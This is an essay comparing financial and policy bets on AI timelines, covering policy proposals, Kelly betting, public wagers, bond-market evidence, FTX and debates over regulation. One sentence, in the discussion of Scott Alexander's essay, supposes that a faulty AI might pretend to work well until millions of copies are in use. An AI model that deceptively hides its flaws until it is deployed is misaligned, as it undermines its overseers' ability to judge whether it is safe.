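# Political and financial bets on AI: how their risks differ and how to weigh reputational and strategic costs

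## Two ways to bet on AI: money and policy

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world soon can act on that expectation with money, for instance by buying shares in chipmakers or wagering against someone who disagrees. They can also use their influence to back a law or a candidate, or to warn the public. In both cases they do well if AI develops roughly as they expect and badly if it doesn't. The financial risks are fairly familiar, but the risks of using influence are less so, and one of the plainest accounts of them comes from inside an AI company.

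Jack Clark, a co-founder of Claude developer Anthropic, was running the company's policy work in March 2025 when he wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, that powerful AI would likely arrive during the current US presidential term. He wanted to be more open about this belief, but was "worried about making short-timeline-contingent policy bets". Timelines are a person's probabilities for when AI will transform the world, and short timelines put much of that probability in the next few years. A policy that depends on short timelines is worth having if AI comes soon but may be a mistake if it comes late.

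### Clark's two lists

Until then, Clark wrote, he had advocated "no regret" actions, which would help whenever powerful AI arrived, whether in 2030, 2035 or 2040. His four examples were building up outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI models, getting governments to monitor the economy closely enough to see AI's effects, investing in chip factories and electricity generation, and putting more into the security of the leading AI developers.

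The trouble was that Clark did not think they would be enough if it arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, which he increasingly feared it might. Very short timelines could call for stronger measures, and their backers would regret those if AI turned out to be slower. He named three:

- Far tighter security at the leading labs, against hackers and disloyal insiders. Clark expected this to make working there extremely unpleasant. On long timelines it would slow technological progress, and labs that found it onerous might swing away from strict security altogether.
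- Compulsory testing of new models by third parties before release, which companies then did voluntarily. This would add friction to development and risk a backlash. Clark saw a preview in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models.
- Loud talk about specific misuses of AI, perhaps with demonstrations. It might get through to policymakers. If the misuses then failed to appear, the speaker would look like Chicken Little and the audience would be harder to move the next time. Clark added a danger that exists on any timeline, which is that describing a misuse may give somebody the idea.

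Extreme security and compulsory testing are stronger versions of policies on the no-regret list. Clark was happy to pay for better security and to build up outside evaluators, but he feared regretting security so strict that staff hate it and evaluation required by law. The regret therefore depends less on a policy's subject than on how much it burdens people who may later decide they didn't need it. Loud warnings impose nothing on anyone, but they can make the audience less willing to believe what it is told afterwards.

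Clark thought the safe list would almost certainly be inadequate if AI comes soon, but he left open whether advocates should go beyond it.

The four measures are no-regret only with respect to timelines, and they still take staff or political effort. Later in 2025, Clark described in *Import AI 410* what policy moves demand of officials. An official who wants the government to understand AI better has to take staff from other work or strike a political deal to pay for new ones. Changing the law is harder still. The official must use political capital to build a coalition, face attacks for being too weak and for being too strong, and then answer to hostile critics for the results for years. Even without a change in the law, a statistics office that assigns ten economists to AI's effect on jobs has ten fewer for everything else, whenever AI arrives.

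Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to giving timelines so much weight. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) wants an indefinite pause on developing frontier models until it is safe to continue. She argues that the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years, so most revisions of timelines "simply are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention". By her reasoning, a pause belongs on the no-regret list, although it is stricter than anything Clark mentions. The disagreement is over how much would be lost if a pause began ten years too early. Someone who thinks AI will be very dangerous whenever it arrives can accept a ten-year delay, while someone who thinks the danger is small will object to losing ten years of medical progress and economic growth. Clark's essay varies only the date AI arrives, but how one classifies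 a policy also depends on how dangerous one expects AI to be.

### What counts as a bet

A financial bet is a position that gains or loses money depending on how AI develops. It can be a share, a wager, a loan or a prediction-market contract, which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. For example, buying a chipmaker's shares because you expect AI companies to keep ordering chips is a financial bet.

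A policy bet commits influence, money or reputation to a law, candidate, campaign or public warning whose value depends on how AI develops. Anthropic made a clear one in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had so far favoured policies that "preserve optionality", meaning they keep choices open until more is known. The main example was laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now proposed that qualified third parties should have to test every model above a threshold of computing power, and that the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous one. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposal. Clark had put compulsory testing on his regretful list fifteen months earlier.

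Amodei argues that the bet has become much safer. In his view, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law written then would probably have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. His defence is fair for cybersecurity, but the tests would also cover biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind, so in those areas the proposal still relies on what he expects to happen.

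Opponents of regulation also make policy bets. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It planned to target candidates determined to regulate AI, copying a cryptocurrency campaign that the magazine The Argument describes as very successful. Some of its backers may only want to protect their investments. But for those who support it because of their views about AI, the money is well spent only if AI turns out to need little regulation.

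The stake is what the bettor, or anyone else, loses if the bet goes wrong. A person who wagers $1,000 that AI will pass some test has a stake of $1,000. If Amodei's testing law proved to be a mistake, the stake would include the delays to developers and their customers as well as whatever Anthropic had spent. It would also include some of Anthropic's reputation, which was at risk from the first day because critics could attack the company's motives without waiting for evidence about AI. On the day the essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

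Settlement is the agreed event that decides who won a bet and ends it. For example, FrontierMath is a test made up of hundreds of hard mathematics problems. When it came out in November 2024, the best AI systems scored 2%. Two people could have bet that month on whether any system would pass 90% by the end of 2026. Clark, in *Import AI 477*, puts the top score at 94%, so the person who bet yes would have collected by now.

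Most of what people care about is harder to define than a test score. Transformative AI means AI able to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution or faster. In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests possible markers, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord compares the approach to advanced AI with a walk up a mountain into cloud. The hikers can see the cloud from below and will later agree that they are above it, but they cannot say at which step they entered it. A bet on "transformative AI by 2030" therefore needs a narrower test, or the two sides may disagree about who won.

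Ord also cites a forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, who gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. By these figures, a policy that succeeds only if such AI arrives in the current term has a 72% chance of failing. Ord, whose median date for transformative AI is 2038, gives only a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, so a policy that needed it by then would have a 90% chance of failing.

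That isn't a decisive objection. People are right to buy fire insurance even though nearly every year they turn out not to need it. Ord recommends hedging in this sense, by putting more effort into preparing for AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. So someone can support compulsory testing while thinking that AI will probably be slow to arrive. Ord worries that people who work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and are "actively betting" on early AI. A public hedge is also hard to tell from a prediction. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

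### Forecasts and research grants

Making a forecast is a much smaller commitment than making a policy bet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. If no such system exists by then, Clark's record as a forecaster will suffer a little, but no law will have to be repealed.

In October 2026 Clark, by then Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit, went further at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. He compared AI companies without robust legislation to a race car let loose at night without brakes (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI*, 2026). The next day, in an IMF lecture later published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he told economists and policymakers that the singularity, a period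 in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, had begun. He also asked for "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies building it. The Bangkok appearances reflect much the same belief as the forecast, but they are policy bets because Clark asked people with power to act on it.

A forecast can also put more than the forecaster's own record at risk. If the predicted year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the wider community along with the forecaster, according to Forethought's essay.

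A donation to research is also not quite a policy bet. Suppose a donor pays for better ways to measure what AI models can do, and AI then develops slowly. The donor spent the money earlier than necessary, but the methods still exist, no official spent political capital on them, and hardly anyone had a reason to organise against them. Giving to a group that lobbies or campaigns is more likely to provoke opposition. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects newly rich employees of AI labs to look for ways to change policy with their money. He argues that because there are few organisations to fund, they could end up "overextending into their political bet" and provoke a forceful backlash.

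### What can be checked, and what to compare

Earlier expectations about what AI would be able to do by now can largely be checked, but many about its effects on jobs, growth and politics cannot yet be. Simon Willison (2025), quoting *Politico*, recorded Clark's expectation that developers would build powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By December 2026 the best model had solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and an AI system had proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. However, Clark also reports a top score of only 36% on games and web tasks that require quick reactions.

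Clark's worry raises two questions. The first is whether financial and policy bets differ in kind or only in degree. If they differ only in degree, an investor's habits of keeping each position small enough to survive its loss, diversifying, and planning an exit also work for policy bets. If they differ in kind, a policy bet can cause losses that have no counterpart in a portfolio, and those habits won't protect against them.

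The other question is how this difference should change people's behaviour. It might make them more cautious, because a failed regulation can do as much harm as it was meant to do good, whereas a failed company goes bust. It might make them less cautious, because Clark thought the no-regret measures too weak for short timelines, and anyone who stops at those measures is in effect betting that AI will develop slowly. Or people might stay equally cautious overall but about different things, such as how they word a warning or which allies they choose.

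The comparison covers seven dimensions, two of which need explaining. Price means the odds or market value from which a bettor can learn, before committing, what other people think a position is worth. Credibility means how much an audience changes its mind when a given speaker makes a claim.

| Dimension | To ask of a financial bet | To ask of a policy bet |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | Can the bettor lose more than the sum put in? | How much can a mistaken law or warning cost in all? |
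| Who bears it | Does the loss stop with the people who made the bet? | How much falls on people who never chose it? |
| Price | What do the odds or the share price reveal beforehand? | What could show a backer that the cost is too high? |
| Settlement | Which event ends the bet, and who judges it? | Does any event show who was right? |
| Others' responses | Do other traders change the chance of winning? | Do opponents or allies change it? |
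| Credibility | Does a loss make people trust the bettor less? | Does a failure make people trust the speaker, or the speaker's group, less? |
| Reversibility | How quickly can the bettor sell, and at what cost? | How hard is it to repeal the law or withdraw the warning? |

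## How a financial bet limits and prices a loss

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and an ally that AI would soon make the US economy grow explosively. Under the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the believers staked $60,000 and the sceptics $240,000. The believers win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier.

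Nobody involved can lose more than a known sum. MacAskill risks $10,000 and Moll $40,000, adjusted for inflation, however the economy turns out. Both men chose to take part and could use the odds to decide. At four to one, the bet breaks even for someone who puts the chance of explosive growth at 20%. For each dollar staked on explosive growth, someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain 50 cents, and someone who puts it at 10% expects to lose 50 cents. Anyone considering joining can compare their own estimate with odds that informed opponents have accepted.

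Most of the clauses deal with settlement. The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound after a recession won't win the bet. The population must include only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions cannot change the result.

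A shareholder can sell on any trading day at the market price, but MacAskill cannot leave the wager early unless Moll agrees. No one holds the money in the meantime. The terms describe the bet as "an honor commitment backed by reputation", so even this contract relies partly on reputation, which the parties cannot count in dollars.

### How much to stake

Knowing the most you can lose is little comfort if that sum is everything you have. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth people should stake when they have an advantage and expect to bet many times. His rule is

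f = p − (1 − p)/b

where f is the share of wealth to stake, p is the probability of winning, and b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins.

In *The Kelly Criterion*, Ben Lynn considers a bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. At even odds, the fraction to stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the bettor should stake 20% of her current wealth on heads at every toss. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Over many tosses she wins about 60% of the time, so her wealth grows by about 2% per toss (1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 = 1.0203).

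Staking more raises her average result but soon makes her typical result worse:

| Share of wealth staked | Growth in average wealth per bet | Typical growth per bet in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

In the last row, she stakes everything on each of ten tosses and has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing, even though every bet has a positive expected value. Her average final wealth is 6.2 times what she started with, but all of that average comes from the 0.6% chance of ten heads in a row, which would multiply her money by 1,024.

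People with financial training often misjudge how much to bet. Lynn describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 such people and let them bet for half an hour on a coin weighted to land heads 60% of the time, with winnings capped at $250. About 95% should have reached the cap by following Kelly's rule, but only 21% did, and 28% went bust.

The rule is also only as good as the probability used in it. If the coin is really fair and the bettor still stakes 20%, her error of ten percentage points means she loses about 2% a toss instead of gaining 2%. Anyone sizing a bet on AI has to expect larger errors than that. Gamblers who doubt their own estimates often stake half the Kelly amount or less.

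People have long argued over whether Kelly's rule proves anything or merely assumes its conclusion. The essay *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that nearly every defence of the rule relies somewhere on logarithmic utility. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. When it is logarithmic, each doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 matters as much as going from $1 million to $2 million, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Someone who instead values every extra dollar equally should stake everything on the 60% coin, ten times running, and accept near-certain ruin for the tiny chance of a fortune. Repeating the bet doesn't make this a mistake by her own standards, and if it seems mad to us, that is because we value money differently.

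Kelly wrote that his reason for using logarithms had "nothing to do with the value function" of the gambler. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, and over enough of them a Kelly bettor will almost certainly be ahead of someone who stakes any other fixed share. That theorem doesn't show that anyone should care more about what will almost certainly happen than about the average. The objection therefore defeats the claim that everyone must follow Kelly, but it is much weaker against the rule as practical advice. The essay ends by calling it a decent rule of thumb, since most people seem to value money roughly logarithmically. The objection justifies larger risks only for people who think their ten-billionth dollar would do as much good as their first.

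### Wagers as tests of belief

Many public bets are too small to matter to anyone's wealth. People make them to show that they mean what they say and to create a record.

The best-known example is a bet on metal prices that the economist Julian Simon proposed to the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980. Ehrlich had predicted that a growing population would run short of resources, while Simon thought human ingenuity would keep them plentiful. Ehrlich and two colleagues notionally bought $200 each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

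Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, because prices can't fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. The bet also settled less than people often suppose, because it covered only five prices in one decade, and Ehrlich would have won if it had started in many other years of the twentieth century.

Betting on human extinction has a more basic difficulty, because a person who predicts it correctly cannot collect. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) got round this by paying first. He gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will kill everyone, so Yudkowsky can spend the money before any extinction happens. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

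The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, and it doesn't seem to. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan wrote that he saw himself as mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below that. If they do, a pessimist who can borrow at ordinary rates would do better to go to a bank, since extinction would cancel that debt too. That is true whether he puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 95%, so we can infer little about his estimate from his accepting the terms. Yudkowsky himself warned readers not to treat the bet as a considered forecast. He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly wanted to put Caplan's winning streak on the side of humanity's survival.

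Caplan repeated the bet nine years later, on terms much better for him. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on the same date in 2030. That would be a return of at least 19% a year over less than four years. Caplan argues that pessimists should like their side of the bet more than in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. He adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years.

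Prepayment requires the optimist to trust that the pessimist will have the money in 2030, but someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Trust matters in other long bets too. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who suspects it will, agreed to let Caplan judge the outcome. That makes sense only if Karnofsky thinks a reputation for honest betting is worth more than $5,000 to Caplan.

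### Would a habit of betting curb exaggeration?

Caplan wants bets like these to become normal in politics. In a 2015 post on Econlib, he argued that advocates of government action exaggerate because sober probabilities do not persuade voters. No hawk, for example, says that invading Libya would cut the risk of disaster from 54% to 52%. If everyone laughed at public figures who refused to bet large sums on their literal words, those figures would have to stop promising utopia or predicting doom. Caplan expected that governments would then do less, which he welcomed as a libertarian.

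Readers replied that opponents of government action exaggerate as well. An industry lobbyist who says a safety law will drive AI developers abroad would have to put money on it, just like a campaigner who says AI will cause a disaster by 2028. So the norm might reduce exaggeration on both sides without making government smaller.

A more serious reply is that politicians can retreat to claims that no bet could settle. One reader's example was the claim that there will be more jobs with a law than without it. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can count the jobs in the other. Claims about AI policy usually have this form. Suppose Congress makes developers submit new models for testing and no catastrophe follows. Supporters can credit the law and opponents can say the danger was never real, so neither side loses the bet. People could still bet on some of the forecasts behind the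 law, such as when an AI system will first be able to design a biological weapon. But two people who agreed on every such forecast could disagree about whether the law was worth passing.

### Why AI is hard to bet on with money

Even someone with money and a definite view of AI may struggle to find an investment that matches that view. The blog Strange Loop Canon points out that a person who fears AI will destroy humanity and buys shares in the chipmaker Nvidia has bet only that AI will be important, not that it will destroy humanity.

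Shares are an awkward choice for optimists too, because they could be right about AI and about company profits and still lose money. If AI speeds up economic growth, companies should earn more, but interest rates should also rise, which reduces what investors will pay today for a given future profit. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, shows that the effect of higher interest rates on share prices can outweigh the effect of higher profits.

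An investor can also lose money on a correct prediction if the timing is wrong. Suppose she expects AI to cause a market crash and spends 5% of her remaining wealth each year on options that would pay out in a crash. After ten years without one, she has spent about 40% of her original wealth. She may give up a year before the crash, and if she borrowed to buy the options, her lender may force her to stop sooner.

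A winning position may also never pay out because nobody is left to pay it. Investors can hope to sell at a profit before the end if they expect other people to become frightened first, but not if they expect AI to kill everyone without warning. Strange Loop Canon at first doubts this excuse for not betting, then accepts it. It suggests staking time and reputation on public predictions instead, and likens this to buying a cheap option, because the forecaster has little to lose and gains a higher profile if the prediction comes true. Clark's fear of looking like Chicken Little suggests that forecasters sometimes have more to lose.

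### What interest rates reveal about AI

Government bonds avoid one of the problems with shares, because in theory their yields should rise whether AI goes well or badly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in January 2023. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer lenders more, which raises the real interest rate (what a lender earns after inflation).

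In the simplest version, the real rate equals ρ + σg, where ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they won't live to see it), g is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly they prefer to keep their spending even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

Actual rates were nowhere near that. The 30-year real rate in the US ended 2022 at 1.6%. Under one well-known set of forecasts, which gave a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the rate in the model was about three percentage points higher than it would be with no prospect of such AI. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 points. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. They estimated that if investors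 were wrong, traders who bet against US government bonds could make about $1 trillion in total when rates corrected.

People who believed in short timelines could thus make a financial bet and perhaps get rich. One fund the authors mention would have returned about 162% if long-term rates had risen by three points. It magnifies losses just as much, so by the same arithmetic a one-point fall would have cost the investor about 54%. The bet could also make money without showing that the investor was right about AI. Real rates rose by about two points during 2022, which the authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy, so anyone who had bet against bonds that January made money.

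Other economists have since disputed the link between AI and interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something far better in ten years, people have a reason to save it, and rates could fall. Caleb Maresca has built two models and reached opposite conclusions about rates. In the first (Maresca, 2025), households save heavily to secure a share of an automated economy, but the prospect of transformative AI still pushes rates up. In the second, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

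The bond market has reacted to AI in a direction the original argument did not predict. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading labs released major models. Yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Nvidia's share price showed no comparable pattern.

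In the simplest model, these results mean that each release led investors to expect slower growth in consumption, or to think an extreme outcome, whether extinction or limitless abundance, less likely. The drop in expected annual growth would total about 1.5 percentage points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find that surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while making holders of safe bonds poorer and more anxious to save. It might make the rich richer, and the rich save more of what they have. Or it might improve the US government's finances and so make its debt safer, though the cost of insuring against a US default barely moved around the releases.

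Overall, rates have nevertheless risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, report that estimates of the natural real rate, the level around which rates settle once temporary shocks pass, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They found that the changes in the days around AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so news about models does not explain the rise. AI may still be raising rates through the money it absorbs. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, writes that investment in data centres pushes rates up, although weaker investment in housing offsets this for now. Data-centre investment could have this effect even if no investor expected AI to transform civilisation.

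The release-date evidence makes it hard to argue that bond investors ignore AI, but it doesn't show what they believe, because the fall in yields is consistent with both optimism and pessimism about growth. The four-to-one odds in Moll's bet convert directly to a probability of 20%. Getting a probability from a bond yield requires knowing which economic model is right, and specialists disagree about that.

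### When other people bear the loss

When someone borrows to make a financial bet, part of the loss can fall on the lender. Financial bets are often said to differ from policy bets because the loss stays with the person who made the bet, which is true for MacAskill and Moll but not always true when there is debt. For example, an investor who has $100 and borrows $400 can buy $500 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, she has lost her $100. If they fall by 30%, they are worth $350 and her lender may be $50 short. Lenders usually know about this risk and charge interest for it, so people who do not know that they are lending are worse off.

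FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held money for its customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) records Judge Lewis Kaplan's statement, at the March 2024 sentencing, that Bankman-Fried had known Alameda was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, the exchange did not have their money and went bankrupt within days.

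Bankman-Fried's theory of risk fits the objection to Kelly. He meant to give his fortune away, and he thought good causes could use the second $10 billion about as well as the first. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes an interview in which the host, Rob Wiblin, said that an altruist should be much more open than other people to staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. Bankman-Fried replied, "Completely agree." Tyler Cowen once asked him whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. At those odds, a bettor following Kelly's rule would stake 2% of their wealth. A bettor who staked everything each time would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten rounds.

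The case for ignoring risk fails here, even if one accepts its view of money, because it treats a lost fortune as a gift that never arrives and leaves out the people who were relying on the money. FTX's customers had agreed to store money with the exchange, not to bet it. Charities were relying on the money too. The FTX Future Fund had promised large sums to projects on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. Its whole team resigned in the week of the collapse, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants. Some groups had already spent their grants when the bankruptcy estate sought to recover the money. The effective altruism movement, which had inspired Bankman-Fried's giving and held him up as a model donor, shared in the disgrace.

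FTX made an excellent bet on AI in 2021, when it bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Its bankruptcy estate had to raise cash, and it sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion in total, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. An 8% share of that would be about $77 billion, though new share issues since 2021 would have reduced FTX's portion.

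The Anthropic stake and a recovery in cryptocurrency prices helped the FTX estate enough that its lawyer told a court in early 2024 that it expected to repay customers in full, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. Customers would receive the value of their accounts in November 2022, so those who had held bitcoin missed its later rise. No comparable process existed for the charities, and a court could not calculate what was owed for a cancelled research project or for the trust that a movement had lost.

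## What a policy bet puts at stake, and for whom

FTX's customers lost money on bets they had never agreed to because the exchange misused their deposits. A policy bet affects people who never agreed to it even when everyone behaves honestly, since a law binds its opponents as well as its supporters. That is part of the argument that policy bets differ from financial bets in kind, which has three premises:

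1. Other people bear most of the loss, and a campaign can do harm by succeeding.
2. Nobody can look up a price for the bet beforehand, or name an event that settles it afterwards.
3. Making the bet changes the chance of the outcome it is about.

### When a campaign succeeds and does harm

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued for the first premise in a talk to effective altruists. Donors in that movement often back many long shots in the hope that a few huge successes will make up for the rest. Ngo thinks this suits start-ups, because the worst that normally happens is that the company goes bust, which is "not so bad". But someone who shapes AI regulation can have a massive positive or negative effect.

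Suppose a donor puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth is worth $30 million to her, so she gains $20 million. She then puts $1 million into each of ten campaigns for new laws. Eight achieve nothing, one produces a law worth $30 million to the public, and one produces a law that costs the public $40 million. Together, she and the public lose $20 million, including the $10 million she spent. She may never find out about the public's loss, because she spends the same amount whether the laws help or hurt.

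Ngo uses environmentalism as a warning example. He blames the movement for blocking nuclear power and so causing climate change, for environmental rules that slow clean energy construction, and for opposing geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. He also blames it for the shortage of new housing in Western countries, the campaign against overpopulation, and the blocking of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. But he credits environmentalists with steering a lot of money into solar power, and he asked his audience to take his claims about 80% as strongly as he made them.

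He could picture AI safety advocates doing comparable damage:

- Restrictions on open models could slow research into how AI systems work internally.
- Concentrating control over AI in a few hands could set the stage for a takeover.
- Badly designed rules could become an obstacle to using safety techniques.
- Too much bureaucracy could keep start-ups from forming, which Ngo thinks may be happening in Europe partly because of the EU's AI Act.
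- Advocacy could speed up AI development or damage relations between the US and China.

Ngo offered these as possibilities without saying how likely they were. His environmental cases show that a well-meaning movement can do great harm, but he picked them because they went wrong. An estimate of how often regulation backfires would also have to count successes such as the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting refrigerants.

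Those two products also count against the other half of his contrast, because companies sold them and the people they harmed were mostly not shareholders. If an AI company is right about the dangers of its own technology, it could likewise do much more harm than its bankruptcy would. The contrast works for an ordinary software start-up, but not for a laboratory building the most powerful models, whose failures could affect people as widely as a bad law does.

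### Nuclear power and bets on civilisation

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working at OpenAI in February 2023 when he wrote the blog post *Should GPT exist?*, which used nuclear power to explain why he would not join calls to shut AI down. In his account, the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s were certain that they were saving the world, but they tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and created today's climate crisis.

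Activists probably account for only part of the extra fossil fuel burned in place of nuclear power, and nobody can say with much confidence how large a part. Gruber (2026) quotes an essay by Jim Prosser, who argues that disasters killed nuclear power and that the industry had not built up public trust beforehand. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, more than a hundred planned US reactors never went ahead. But utilities had begun cancelling orders even before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose.

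The blogger Scott Alexander accepts Aaronson's lesson about nuclear power but not its extension to AI. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, he grants that building reactors at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls, but says it would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. He then applies Kelly's rule for sizing bets, under which a gambler who wins an even-odds bet 75% of the time should stake half her money each time and never all of it. He argues that society should take many bets on things like drugs and reactors because it can recover if one fails, whereas developing a technology that could destroy the world stakes everything at once.

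Alexander imagines ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. In that case, a few people die in accidents and the rest live in safety and abundance. If the ten technologies were instead like AI, with the same odds, everybody would die unless all ten went well, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

His readers criticized the argument on several grounds, and some objected to the odds. If each of the ten technologies carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving them all. The comparison with Kelly therefore cannot settle a disagreement about the risk, and opponents of nuclear power might have claimed frightening odds of disaster too.

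Others said that AI research is thousands of small bets. Developers can build one model, see how it behaves and then decide whether to build a bigger one, just as a Kelly bettor raises her stakes as she wins. But according to Alexander's essay, a faulty AI might pretend to work well until millions of copies were in use, so a run of good results might not show that the next bet was safe.

One reader used the same rule to argue against a ban, saying that a ban is the all-or-nothing choice because a developer can proceed gradually. This is unconvincing for a temporary ban, which leaves people alive to change their minds, but the argument is stronger if another disaster is likely during the ban. Another reader pointed out that a country that gives up AI is still exposed to what other countries build, unlike a gambler who walks out of a casino.

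The idea of never staking everything applies to laws as well as technologies. France kept building reactors while other countries stopped, and still gets most of its electricity from them, so the world did not lose nuclear power altogether. A mistaken AI law in one state leaves other states free to try something else, whereas a mistaken worldwide ban would not.

### The cost of doing nothing

The obvious reply to Ngo is that leaving AI alone also imposes losses on people who never agreed to them. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Aaronson makes the converse point that,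 while people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models on an unsuspecting world, one can equally ask what right anyone would have to take them away now.

This reply refutes any argument that policymakers should do nothing because other people would bear the loss. It also strengthens the contrast with finance. An investor who is unsure about Nvidia can decide not to buy its shares without leaving anyone noticeably worse off. A governor with a bill on his desk can't avoid the choice in the same way, because signing and vetoing both expose the public to a risk.

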